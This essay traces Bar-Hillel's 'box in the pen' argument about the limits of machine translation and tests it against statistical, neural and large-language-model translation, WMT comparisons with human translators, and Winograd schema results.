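# Bar-Hillel's "box in the pen" argument and statistical and neural machine translation

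## Bar-Hillel's argument, 1949 to 1971

In 1960, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, published the "box in the pen" argument about the limits of machine translation. It rests on the English sentence "The box was in the pen." In a story about a child's toy box, readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know that a toy box is too big to fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel held that no computer program could make that choice, and that computers working alone would therefore not translate as well as people do.

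In May 1951 Bar-Hillel took a job at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that Hutchins (1997), in *Looking back to 1952*, describes as the first full-time post in machine translation. His task was to review its prospects, and he built no system himself. He also organised the first conference on machine translation, held at MIT in June 1952. It had eighteen participants, according to *The first MT conference, 1952* (Hutchins, 1992).

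Seven years later the field had grown enormously. After touring the American research centres, Bar-Hillel (1960) estimated in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* that the worldwide effort in 1958 involved the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and three million dollars. Many of the groups were working towards what he called "fully automatic high quality translation" (FAHQT), meaning machine output as good as a qualified human translator's, with no human editing. Bar-Hillel thought this was a waste of money and talent. He wanted the groups to combine a machine with a post-editor, a person who corrects the machine's translation, and he included the argument about the pen as an appendix to his survey to show why the post-editor was necessary.

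### Weaver's proposal

Bar-Hillel set out to refute an idea from Warren Weaver, a Rockefeller Foundation official whose memorandum of July 1949, *Translation*, started much of the American research on machine translation. Weaver (1949) asked his readers to imagine a book behind a mask with a hole one word wide. Someone who sees only the word "fast" cannot tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless". If the hole is widened to show N words on either side, and N is large enough, the meaning becomes clear. Weaver wanted to know the smallest N that would give the right meaning in "a tolerable fraction of cases". He supposed that it might be zero for an article on a known mathematical subject, and that five would not be enough for reliable choices in sociology.

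Weaver saw that a program could not look up each stretch of 2N + 1 words in a dictionary of phrases. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words and N = 2, there are 2,000⁵ possible sequences, or about 32 million billion. He hoped for a more practical way to use the nearby words and called for statistical studies of meaning. He did not promise FAHQT, writing that "perfect" translation was almost surely out of reach but that translation with a stated percentage of error was almost surely possible.

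Abraham Kaplan of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, studied how many neighbouring words on each side are needed to resolve a word's ambiguity. In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), Bar-Hillel reported with approval Kaplan's finding that two words on either side reduce the ambiguity nearly as far as possible. Bar-Hillel suspected that one informative neighbour was usually enough. But he already thought that fully automatic translation would be inaccurate for the foreseeable future. To settle meanings, he wrote, a machine would need the relative frequencies of word sequences in the foreign language, and German alone would probably have billions of word pairs. Otherwise, the machine would need a "learning" organ, which engineers had hardly begun to build.

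### The sentence and the four claims

Bar-Hillel wrote a first version of the argument, *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959), for a conference in Paris in June 1959. In it, he challenged the experts in the room to show him where he was wrong. People usually cite the 1960 appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*.

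In Bar-Hillel's four-sentence story, Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The third sentence is "The box was in the pen", and in the fourth, John is very happy. For simplicity, Bar-Hillel allowed "pen" only two senses, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Every competent reader picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would let a computer do the same, except by an arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

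His reasoning contains four claims, which have since fared differently and which are worth keeping apart. The numbers are not his.

1. Choosing the right sense of "pen" takes world knowledge, that is, facts about things that are not part of knowing a language. Here the facts are the usual sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens.
2. Reading more of the surrounding text does not by itself supply that knowledge.
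3. Nobody can give a machine that knowledge, because the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
4. FAHQT is therefore unattainable.

The first claim is the best supported. Léon Dostert, who led the translation group at Georgetown University, had listed seven sources of information for fixing the meaning of a word, and Bar-Hillel pointed out that none of them settles the meaning of "pen" in the toy box example. Readers settle it by their sense of how big things are. Bar-Hillel acknowledged that this makes the reading only nearly certain, since the paragraph could come from a fairy tale or a dream. Grammar can depend on world knowledge in the same way. *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), an article for general readers, gives the phrase "slow neutrons and protons", where the words alone leave open whether the protons are slow too. An expert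 can usually tell from background knowledge.

The story about little John is a flawed test, though. "Little" and "toy" both suggest a child, as does a playpen, so a program that only linked such words with one another could pick the right sense of "pen" without any notion of size.

Bar-Hillel gave a better example in a parenthesis, the pair of sentences "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen." He used it against the "thesaurus" method, which was meant to choose between senses by grouping related words. Because "inkstand" is nearby, such a method might translate "pen" into French as *plume*, a writing pen. That is right for the first sentence but wrong for the second, where the pen must be an enclosure. The two sentences contain the same words, so a method that uses only nearby words must translate "pen" the same way in both and get one wrong. A program that also used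 word order would still need some substitute for knowing that an inkstand is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.

In his proposal, Weaver had said that the middle word of a book is unambiguous to someone who has read the whole book. Bar-Hillel agreed, but only for the intelligent readers the author had in mind. The author can leave out what those readers already know, so a computer that takes in the same pages gets the words without that knowledge. Bar-Hillel still thought context was useful, and he called the immediate neighbourhood of a word a very powerful clue. His second claim, that more text "as such" is not enough, leaves open what a machine might extract from text if it had some way of working out facts from it.

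### The encyclopedia and the eight chairs

When Bar-Hillel tried the argument on his colleagues, they first asked why somebody could not supply the machine with the missing facts. He called the idea "utterly chimerical" because the number of facts that a person knows is, in a sense, infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. People don't store all these facts but work them out when they need them, often instantly. An encyclopedia in the machine's memory, however large, would therefore not be enough, and the machine would also have to draw inferences.

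The example shows that storage alone is not enough, but it is much weaker evidence that a machine cannot have the knowledge. A computer that stores the number eight can easily compare it with five or nine whenever the question comes up. Bar-Hillel himself granted that a machine might be capable of the same inferences. He objected that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw them in the circumstances in which an intelligent person would. That objection fairly described the research of 1960, but it does not prove that no "imaginable" program could do so.

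Bar-Hillel's wider philosophy, which Nirenburg (1996) reconstructs from his other writings in *Bar Hillel and Machine Translation*, partly explains his confidence. He believed that only a system of logic could supply the rules of inference that translation needs. Logic works on artificial notations, and putting ordinary sentences into one already takes world knowledge. On this view, a machine needs world knowledge before it can begin to use it. Anyone who thinks that inference does not require formal logic has less reason to accept the third claim.

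Nirenburg, who built translation systems on hand-made models of the world, agreed that a complete store of world knowledge is unattainable but rejected Bar-Hillel's pessimism because an incomplete model can still be useful. His reply has force, since a machine needs only the rough sizes of toy boxes, playpens and writing pens to translate "pen" correctly in Bar-Hillel's example. A universal encyclopedia would be needed only because other sentences require other facts, so the usefulness of an incomplete model depends largely on how often the machine needs a fact it lacks.

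### How much follows about translation

Bar-Hillel wrote that he had no idea how often sentences of this kind occur. He was ready to believe that they are rare in some scientific texts and that a whole article might contain none. But as long as they sometimes occur, he argued, anyone who promises the quality of a qualified human translator will have to employ a post-editor. He also noted that deciding which sense of an ambiguous word the writer intended, now known as word sense disambiguation, comes before finding the right word in another language.

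This last step is weaker than it looks. Elsewhere in the survey, Bar-Hillel explained that his standard was the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and that he was "comparing averages only". By that standard, a machine could fail on the pen sentence and still match the human average if such failures were rare enough or it did better on other things. Whether it could depends on frequencies that he said he did not know. He also made the fourth claim in a weaker and a stronger form. In the appendix he wrote that FAHQT is out of the question "for the foreseeable future", while in the survey he promised an almost complete demonstration that it is unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". His arguments about encyclopedias and chairs support the weaker form at most.

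He had a further reason for thinking that the leftover cases would be serious, which he called the "80% fallacy", a phrase borrowed from earlier writers. In the 1959 version, he supposed that each word of a twenty-word Russian sentence had two possible English renderings, which makes 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. (In 1960 he lowered this to a few tens of thousands by assuming that some words had only one rendering, which does not affect the point.) If a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each, only 3⁴ = 81 combinations remain. The program has eliminated more than 99.99 per cent of the candidates, but it is a fallacy to conclude that the job is nearly done, because a fifth of the words are still undecided and they are the hard ones. He estimated that no existing method could get below five or six undecided words out of twenty without endangering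 the quality of the output. He predicted that the last 20 per cent would take many times the effort of the first 80, and that a few per cent would always stay out of reach.

Bar-Hillel worried especially about errors that nobody would notice. Some groups used single-subject glossaries, which always gave a Russian word in a chemistry paper its usual chemical meaning. This nearly always works, but when it fails, it produces a sentence that makes sense but is wrong, and a post-editor who sees only the English cannot catch it. He objected for the same reason to programs that printed the most frequent translation, producing smooth text that was right "95%" of the time. He preferred rough output that left doubtful choices to a person.

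### Machines that learn

The machines in the appendix work from dictionaries and rules written by people. A machine that improved with experience might escape the argument, and Bar-Hillel took several years to decide whether it would. In the 1959 version he listed machines that learn to translate among the problems worth investigating. In the 1960 survey he doubted that a machine unable to learn would ever consistently translate well, and he expected the MIT group to end up studying learning machines if it kept FAHQT as its goal. By April 1962 he was calling speculation about them "premature" at best. That July he lectured at a NATO summer school in Venice, and he published the lectures in *Four Lectures on Algebraic Linguistics and Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962). The fourth is titled "Why machines won't learn to translate well".

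Bar-Hillel began with five things a good human translator needs: mastery of the source language, mastery of the target language, general background knowledge, expertise in the subject, and intelligence, a term he admitted nobody understood very well. He had never expected computers to have the background knowledge or the expertise. A decade earlier, he had expected them to master the two languages, and had hoped that writers unwittingly leave enough formal clues in their texts for a clever program to translate without understanding. "It just didn't turn out this way", he told his audience. Even the grammar was proving harder than expected. One of the best programs of the day had recently needed twelve minutes, and about $100 of computer time, to analyse a 35-word sentence, and it returned several possible analyses. Its makers had since cut the time to about a minute, but someone else still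 had to choose between the analyses.

Bar-Hillel argued that a machine could not learn what nobody had managed to program. His main reason was that human beings have an inborn faculty of language, for which he used the linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's term *faculté de langage*. Children master most of the grammar of their language by the age of four or five, after hearing and speaking no more than a few hundred thousand utterances. In his view, they can do this because evolution has given the human brain a special structure for language. Computers have no such structure, and nobody knew enough about it to build it in. He added that after years of patient teaching, monkeys, whose brains he thought superior to computers in many respects, had learned to use only four words intelligently.

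Some researchers proposed having computers find the rules of grammar by "induction", generalising from large amounts of text. Bar-Hillel answered that "induction" was only a magic word here, because every attempt to turn inductive inference into a formal procedure had failed.

He also looked at existing learning machines. Perceptrons, early devices that engineers could train to recognise patterns, improved with training, and so did Arthur Samuel's checkers program. But Samuel had given the program the complete rules of the game and a good set of strategies, which had taken him years to formalise. Training only changed how the program ranked those strategies, and it never had to discover a rule or add a strategy. Bar-Hillel said it would be "disastrous" to go from this to translation.

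The lecture accurately described the machines of 1962, and Bar-Hillel's stated thesis covers only learning machines "as we know them today" or those foreseeable from known principles. But he closed without that limit, pronouncing translation by rigid rules dead and translation by learning "still-born". His reasons do not support so broad a verdict. His comparison with children counts against a machine that gets as little language as a child does. Against a machine with vastly more text, he had only his point about induction, which was a report of failures so far. Nearly all of his case against learning also concerns grammar. He had long assumed that computers could not have background knowledge, and in the lecture he gave no separate argument that a machine could not learn facts, such as the sizes of boxes and pens, from what people write.

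### The revision of 1971

Bar-Hillel returned to the subject in December 1971 with *Some Reflections on the Present Outlook for High-Quality Machine Translation*, a contribution to a University of Texas study of whether FAHQT was feasible. He wrote that almost everyone by then agreed that a machine could translate well only if it had in some sense understood the text. Full understanding, he now argued, required more than knowing the sizes of things. It also required taking account of who had produced the text, when, where and for what audience, and what that audience already knew. No adequate theory of these matters existed, and he thought one unlikely to appear soon.

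He took back part of his earlier position, writing that he had first used the term "high quality" in "a much too absolute sense". A translation that is good enough for one reader may not be for another, or for the same reader in a different situation, and poor output may become acceptable if the reader can put questions to the computer. This weakens the fourth claim considerably, because a program that lacks a human translator's knowledge may still produce a useful translation. He had not changed his mind about the original goal. The attempt to match a good human translator across the board had led to "a dead end", he wrote, and he recommended that researchers look into machine aids for human translators, human help for translating machines, and low-quality translation with no human help. He advised them to try out every program on its users immediately and let the users decide how much quality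 they would give up for speed.

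## Statistical and neural translation, 1990 to 2026

Researchers first responded to Bar-Hillel by writing the missing facts down by hand. In the 1970s and 1980s several groups, including Nirenburg's, built translation programs around models of the world. Macklovitch (1996), in *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right*, a talk from 1995, reviewed the results. Like Bar-Hillel, Macklovitch stressed that a program must also reason with the facts it holds, for instance from the rule that an object is normally smaller than whatever contains it. By 1995 everyone in the field accepted that translating unrestricted text takes some world knowledge, but the programs that had any covered only narrow subjects and were "more or less toy systems". Macklovitch knew of no estimate that put machine translation's share of the world's translation market above 5 per cent.

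### Statistical translation

Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM left facts about the world out altogether. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), they proposed to translate by probabilities estimated from counts in a large collection of translated text. Suppose a program has to turn an English sentence e into French. It should choose the French sentence f that is most probable given e, and by Bayes' rule

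P(f|e) = P(f) × P(e|f) / P(e).

P(e) is the same for every candidate, so the program can ignore it and choose the f with the largest value of

P(f) × P(e|f).

P(f), the language model, measures how likely f is as a piece of French, and the program estimates it from French text alone. P(e|f), the translation model, measures how likely e is as the English translation of f, and the program estimates it from pairs of translated sentences. To keep the counting manageable, a typical language model of the period predicted each word from only the two words before it. Its probability for *stylo* after *dans le* ("in the") was roughly the number of times *dans le stylo* occurred in the French text, divided by the number of times *dans le* occurred.

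The table shows how such a program would handle "The box was in the pen." French has *stylo* for a writing pen and *parc* for a playpen, but *parc* also means a park. The numbers are invented, and the rest of the sentence is assumed to count equally for both candidates.

| French word | P("pen" given the French word) | P(French word after *dans le*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| *stylo* | 0.5 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
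| *parc* | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.00001 |

*Parc*, the right answer, wins by two to one, but only because "in the park" is a common phrase. The translation model counts heavily against *parc*, since the English for it is nearly always "park", and the word "box" plays no part in the calculation. If the sentence is "The ink was in the pen", both products stay the same, so the program wrongly chooses *parc* again, which can mean either "playpen" or "park".

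The same program might even translate both of Bar-Hillel's inkstand sentences correctly, again without using any information about the size of inkstands. In the French translations, *dans le* comes before the word for "pen" in "The inkstand was in the pen" but not in "The pen was in the inkstand", so the program could output *parc* for the first and *stylo* for the second.

A program can use more of the sentence if it treats the choice of sense as a separate step. Pedersen (1998), in *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation*, quoted the story of little John and agreed with Bar-Hillel that nobody could supply the facts for every possible ambiguity. Pedersen proposed learning from examples instead. People mark the intended sense of an ambiguous word in many sentences, and the program estimates which features of a sentence go with each sense. If "ink" often appears near writing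 pens and seldom near playpens, the program will choose the right sense in "The ink was in the pen". Marked text was scarce and expensive, so Pedersen also developed methods that group unmarked sentences by context. With either method, the program learns which words tend to occur together. It uses this in place of world knowledge, so it can still fail on the inkstand sentences, which contain the same words.

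Even so, statistical systems came to translate text on almost any subject for the general public. Most people encountered them through Google Translate, which started in 2006, as Christopher Manning (2022) recounts in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*. These systems showed that a program without world knowledge can be useful, which Bar-Hillel had come to accept by 1971, but not that it can match a good translator.

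### Neural translation

Google switched to neural translation in late 2016. A neural translator does without the two separate models and computes the probability of the French sentence directly, one word at a time:

P(f|e) = P(f₁|e) × P(f₂|f₁, e) × P(f₃|f₁, f₂, e) × …

Every factor depends on the whole English sentence and all the preceding French words. The network represents each English word as a long list of numbers. It then revises each list several times through a procedure called attention, which mixes in the lists of the other words, giving some more weight than others. The list for "pen" therefore differs between "The ink was in the pen" and "The box was in the pen". Word order also affects the lists, so the two inkstand sentences produce different ones. When the network reaches the word after *dans le*, it uses the revised lists and the preceding French words to assign a probability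 to every word in its French vocabulary.

This removes the two-word limit, but the design includes no information about the sizes of boxes and pens. Training adjusts the network to make the words a human translator chose more probable, using only sentence pairs as evidence. *Translation in the Wild* (Balashov, 2025) says a good English–German system might have tens of millions of these pairs, from sources such as parliamentary proceedings, news and subtitles. If the pairs seldom show what fits inside what, the network may default to a word's most common translation.

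In *The Box is in the Pen*, He, Wang and colleagues (2020) built a test of 600 pairs of Chinese sentences to measure how often that happens. In 200 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same ambiguous word in different senses, and in the other 400 the grammar is ambiguous. The word *gongguan*, for example, can mean a military attack or a concerted effort to solve a technical problem. In one sentence, troops launch a *gongguan* on an enemy building. In its partner, engineers solve a problem after two years of *gongguan*. Each sentence comes with two English translations, one using "attack" and one using "research", and only one is correct. The network's answer counts as right if it gives the correct translation a higher average log-probability per word than the incorrect one, so guessing would score 50%.

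The better of the two networks that He and colleagues trained was a transformer, the design most language models now use. It got 60.1% of all the items right and 56.5% of those with an ambiguous word.

The results for pairs are worse. He and colleagues report that the network was "consistent" on 31% of the pairs, but this figure includes pairs where it got both sentences wrong. Together with the overall accuracy, it implies that the network got both sentences right in only about 26% of the pairs. In 69% it got one right and one wrong, so it chose the same reading both times, regardless of the rest of the sentence. For ambiguous words alone, the same arithmetic gives about 20% of pairs fully right, compared with 25% for random guessing.

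These were small networks trained on nine million sentence pairs of news, and accuracy was still rising as He and colleagues added data. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of what neural translation could achieve with more text. In a side experiment, He and colleagues gave pairs of English translations, without the Chinese, to BERT, a language model trained on a large body of ordinary text. The largest version rated the right translation as more plausible in 81.8% of the items with an ambiguous word. He and colleagues warn against comparing this directly with the translators' scores, because the procedure and some of the items differ. But the gap is large, which suggests that the translators lacked training on general text. Consistent with this, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) later found, in *Revisiting Commonsense Reasoning in Machine Translation*, that neural translators handle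 common sense better when they start from a network already trained on such text.

### Large language models

A large language model learns from general text on a far greater scale. It is trained mainly to predict the next word, over many billions of words, without being told which passages are translations of each other. Balashov calls translation "a mere side effect" and suggests that the ability has two origins. Some training texts contain a sentence and its translation close together. Many more are unconnected documents that describe the same things in different languages, and the model may learn to link them.

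A model can also learn facts by being trained to predict the next word. Manning argues that almost any knowledge improves the predictions, including that Abraham Lincoln was born in Kentucky in 1809, so a model with enough capacity and enough text ends up with a great deal of it. Models learn sizes less directly, because few people write that a playpen is bigger than a toy box. But people do write about taking a pen out of a pocket, lifting a baby out of a pen, and tripping over a toy box. A model will predict such sentences better if its internal numbers reflect roughly how big these things are, and training keeps whatever improves the predictions.

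This matters for Bar-Hillel's third claim, that a machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which nobody could supply. Nobody has to compile one if the machine can extract the facts from text that people wrote for other purposes. Manning acknowledges that knowledge acquired this way has gaps, but a human translator's knowledge also has gaps.

To translate the pen sentence, a user gives the model the whole story and asks for a French translation. The model repeatedly predicts the next word of a single text made up of the request, the story and the French written so far. Little John, the toy box and anything the model has stored about pens can all affect the probabilities for the word after *dans le*. The model can also write *parc pour bébé*, which means only a playpen. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before its answer, can first compare the sizes in words. That would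 supply both the facts and the reasoning that Macklovitch asked for.

Most published tests of ambiguous words cover models that newer ones have since surpassed. In 2022 Campolungo and colleagues released DiBiMT, a test of how translation systems handle words with several senses. Iyer and colleagues tested large language models on its sentences in 2023. They found that translations improved when the prompt included worked examples or when the models had extra training on ambiguous sentences, according to the summary in Barua, Subramanian and colleagues (2024), *Using Language Models to Disambiguate Lexical Choices in Translation*.

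Barua and colleagues studied a related problem, English words whose meaning another language divides among several words. Farsi, for instance, has separate words for ripe dried dates, soft fresh dates and unripe dates. The test has 1,377 sentences in nine languages, limited to those where most of the native speakers consulted picked the word that the original translation used. GPT-4, the best model overall, picked that word in 67% to 85% of cases, depending on the language. Two dedicated neural translators did better than GPT-4 in Hindi and Telugu.

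Barua and colleagues then had GPT-4 write short rules explaining the differences between the words, and native speakers judged nearly all the rules correct. Giving the rules to two weaker models raised their accuracy by up to 23%, matching or exceeding GPT-4's in some languages. The weaker models could apply the distinctions fairly well once they had them, so their main problem was missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel had expected machines to have trouble both with knowing the facts and with drawing inferences from them, and had thought the inferences at least as hard.

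In 2025 Liu, Lyu and colleagues, in *New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models*, tested four newer models on the Chinese sentences of He and colleagues. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B and the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 all scored between 84 and 85 on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, so reasoning made no visible difference. These scores are not percentages of correct answers and cannot be compared with the 60.1% of 2020. COMET also rewards closeness to a human reference translation. DeepSeek-R1 lost points for the correct sentence "The orchard farmers are harvesting" because the reference was worded differently.

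Automatic measures can miss errors much bigger than the wrong sense of one word. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a system that was asked to translate a piece of film dialogue into Kazakh and produced fluent Russian instead. Three automatic measures, two of them related to COMET, gave the Russian translation the best score.

A test from January 2026 suggests that the models handle word senses less reliably outside English. Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag (2026), in *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs*, took 100 English words with many senses, translated them into nine languages, and asked 16 models for five meanings of each translated word. Between 20% and 41% of the answers, depending on the model, did not match the dictionary. Many of the mistakes carried over a sense from English. One answer for the French *cravate*, a necktie, described trees tied together with neckties,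 because English "tie" can mean either a necktie or to fasten. The test deliberately asks for enough meanings that models run out of real ones, and it gives them no sentence to translate, so the error rates are weak evidence of how often a model would mistranslate "pen" in a story.

### Comparisons with human translators

Bar-Hillel's fourth claim, that fully automatic translation of human quality is unattainable, concerns whole texts. The best evidence on it comes from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose organisers collect new texts, obtain translations from dozens of systems, and have people judge the results. Often the judges also rate, in the same way, a human translation made for the test.

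Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, examined the WMT ratings from 2022 to 2024 in which annotators mark each error and its severity. They report where the human translation placed in each ranking. The 2022 and 2024 English-to-German rankings included two human translations.

| Year | Languages | Place of the human translation |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 |
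| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

Human translators came first in five of the six tests in 2022 and 2023, and in none of the three in 2024. Some of the human translations were poor. In the 2023 Chinese-to-English test, annotators found at least one error in 87% of the human translator's segments, so that ranking reflects the quality of the translator as much as that of the machines. Poor human translation does not explain all of the later results, though. The human translation from English to Spanish had errors in only 19% of its segments, the lowest share in the table, and seven entries still ranked above it.

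The 2025 tests covered more languages and used harder passages of news, speech and social media, which the organisers chose because the best systems were doing so well on ordinary ones. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translation was in the top group for six of 15 language pairs. In those six, no machine was clearly better than the human, though machines may have shared the top group. In the other nine, the judges put at least one machine in a higher group than the human. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, did best overall.

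Bar-Hillel had set the standard at the average qualified translator, and the WMT systems work without a post-editor. By that standard, in the three language pairs of 2024 and at least nine of those tested in 2025, machines had met the goal he called unattainable. But each test compares the machines with only one or two translators, on perhaps 9,000 words of each kind of text, and most of the world's languages have never been included. Kocmi and colleagues also report that, on special test sets, the best systems still made errors with specialist terms, non-standard spelling and grammatical gender in some languages.

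Bar-Hillel's worry about translations that read smoothly but are wrong has also grown more relevant. Errors by older neural systems were often easy to notice because phrases were garbled or text was missing. Balashov notes that the mistakes of large language models are usually fluent and can mislead. A system with a high average rating can still make occasional errors of this kind, which a reader who does not know the source language cannot detect.

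WMT's plans for 2026 partly follow Bar-Hillel's recommendation that a machine translate and a person correct the result. Systems that score translations automatically often need a reference translation for comparison, which human translators used to write. For the 2026 scoring task, WMT (2026) announced that any references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that software had selected and checked.

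## Winograd schemas and what a right answer shows, 1970 to 2026

Ratings of whole translations don't show how a machine arrives at the right sense of a word like "pen". It may have the facts about size that Bar-Hillel thought necessary, or it may rely on associations between words. Winograd schemas are meant to distinguish the two. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by only a word or two, but the difference reverses what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed them in 2010 as a test of machine understanding and named them after Terry Winograd, whose doctoral thesis contained the first example.

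Ernest Davis of New York University wrote most of the published schemas. Davis (2016), in *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, sets four conditions:

1. The two sentences are the same except for one word, or two or three words in a row.
2. Each contains a pronoun that could grammatically refer to at least two things, but readers reliably settle on one.
3. The right choice is different in the two sentences.
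4. Simple methods, such as checking which words tend to occur together, do not give the answer.

The best-known example pairs "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" with the same sentence ending in "small". A thing doesn't fit in a container if the thing is too large or the container is too small, so "it" is the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. A program that always picks the first noun, or always the nearest, gets only one of the two sentences right. Word associations don't help, because trophies and suitcases both come in large and small sizes. Davis rejects a pair about women who stop taking pills because "they" were pregnant or carcinogenic, since only women can be pregnant and only pills can be carcinogenic.

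The trophy and suitcase sentences and Bar-Hillel's box and pen story both involve size and containment, but they require different knowledge. To understand the trophy sentences, a reader needs a general rule about fitting but doesn't need to know how big trophies are. Bar-Hillel's story also requires knowing how big particular things are. The tasks differ too, since the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to in the schema and which sense of a noun the writer meant in Bar-Hillel's story.

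The schema also has a built-in contrast, which Bar-Hillel's famous sentence lacks. A program that always translated "pen" as "playpen" would pass his test. It would fail on his pair of inkstand sentences, although they are not quite a schema, because they swap their nouns and contain no pronoun.

### A test that began with translation

Winograd first used translation to justify his example. In the 1970 thesis, according to Davis, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. English has one word for "they", but French has the masculine *ils* and the feminine *elles*. A translator therefore has to work out that "they" refers to the councilmen in the first version (*ils*) and the women in the second (*elles*). In the 1972 book version of the work, Winograd changed "women" to "demonstrators". This made the right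 reading clearer, but the example no longer tested translation because both groups could now be *ils*.

Davis proposed to restore the connection to translation. Many schemas become translation problems when the two possible referents have different genders in French. The trophy pair already works, because *trophée* is masculine and *valise* (suitcase) is feminine, so "it" should be *il* when the trophy is too large and *elle* when the suitcase is too small. In July 2016 the test was far too hard for the available programs. Given a sentence about girls who sang a song and danced, with no one else mentioned, Google Translate, Bing and Yandex all used the masculine *ils*. Davis could not construct any English sentence that a program translated with a feminine plural pronoun.

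### The tests from 2016 to 2020

That same month, researchers held the only contest based on Levesque's proposal, with a cash prize for matching human performance. The first round consisted of 60 ambiguous pronouns from published writing, which were easier to collect than schemas and did not come in pairs. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* that the best program got 58% right. Nobody won a prize, and the organisers cancelled the second round.

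In January 2020, Davis tested Google Translate and DeepL on 37 English pairs, with French as the target language (*Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation*, 2020). The pairs came from 23 schemas, some of them in two versions.

| Result for the pair | Google Translate | DeepL |
|---|---|---|
| Both sentences right | 3 | 4 |
| Same pronoun in both, so one right and one wrong | 33 | 32 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 1 |
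| One right, the other correctly translated without a pronoun | 1 | 0 |

Tossing a coin for each pronoun would have got about nine pairs fully right. The programs did worse because they nearly always used the same pronoun, usually the masculine. Even DeepL's successes look fragile. It correctly translated the pair about a piano that won't fit through a doorway because it is too wide or too narrow, but failed on the pair about the trophy and the suitcase, which calls for nearly the same reasoning. It also got a pair right in which Joan and Susan telephone Jim and Mark, but failed when the men telephoned the women. A program that had worked out who was calling whom would not fail because the names were swapped.

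By then, language models had already beaten the original English schemas. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues describe the rapid progress in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022). In 2018, systems built on BERT did no better than always giving the most common answer. In May 2019, a system that Kocijan helped build got 72.5% of a standard set of 273 sentences right, and in November another reached 90.1%. People score about 95%. The makers of the successful systems took models trained on large amounts of general text and trained them further on similar problems. The poor results of Google Translate and DeepL two months later are therefore evidence about programs trained mainly on translated sentences, as He and colleagues' comparison with BERT also suggested.

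Kocijan and colleagues nevertheless deny that the winning systems had common sense, partly because of flaws in the test. Trichelair and colleagues had found that simple associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and "it" has to be repaired. A system can pick the roof because people speak of repairing roofs more often than trees. But this flaw cannot explain much of the 90.1% score, because a system with that score that got all 37 right by association would still have got about 89% of the others right. Marking each sentence separately also can't hide a habit of giving the same answer to both sentences in a pair, because 27 errors can affect at most 27 of the roughly 136 pairs.

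Elazar and colleagues made a more serious criticism. When they tightened the scoring and corrected for flaws in the task and the training, existing models performed significantly worse. They also suspected that some answers had leaked into the models' training text. But they studied models trained on labelled examples, and Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis does not cover later models that succeed without such training. An early result also counts against leakage, because in June 2019 a system scored 89.0% on a different set whose test sentences came from previously unreleased schemas.

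Kocijan and colleagues mainly argue that resolving pronouns is a narrow skill. The facts about fitting that a person uses to resolve the pronoun in the trophy sentence also help them to load a van or follow a film in which somebody packs a case. A model trained to resolve pronouns might use the fact that small things fit into large ones only for that purpose. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis in an email that the challenge would produce clever tricks for one kind of sentence, and Kocijan and colleagues conclude that he was right. The argument is strong against the specially trained systems of 2019, but weaker against a general-purpose model that resolves pronouns, translates and answers questions about packing without separate training for each.

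### Pronoun translation since 2020

Davis's list of his own trials, *Reports on Informal Experiments*, runs to July 2025 and includes no repeat of the 37 pairs. In March 2023 he tried some related sentences on newer programs, including ChatGPT and Bing Chat (*Machine Translate fails on simple sentences*, Davis 2023). One was "The doctor and her sister shouted to Jacques, but they weren't loud enough." All six programs wrongly used *ils* for the two women. When Davis changed "doctor" to "secretary", three of them, including ChatGPT, switched to the correct *elles*. The word "her" marks the person as a woman in both versions, so those three were relying on the association of secretaries with women. Davis chose the sentences because programs failed on them, and he warns against treating the collection as a benchmark.

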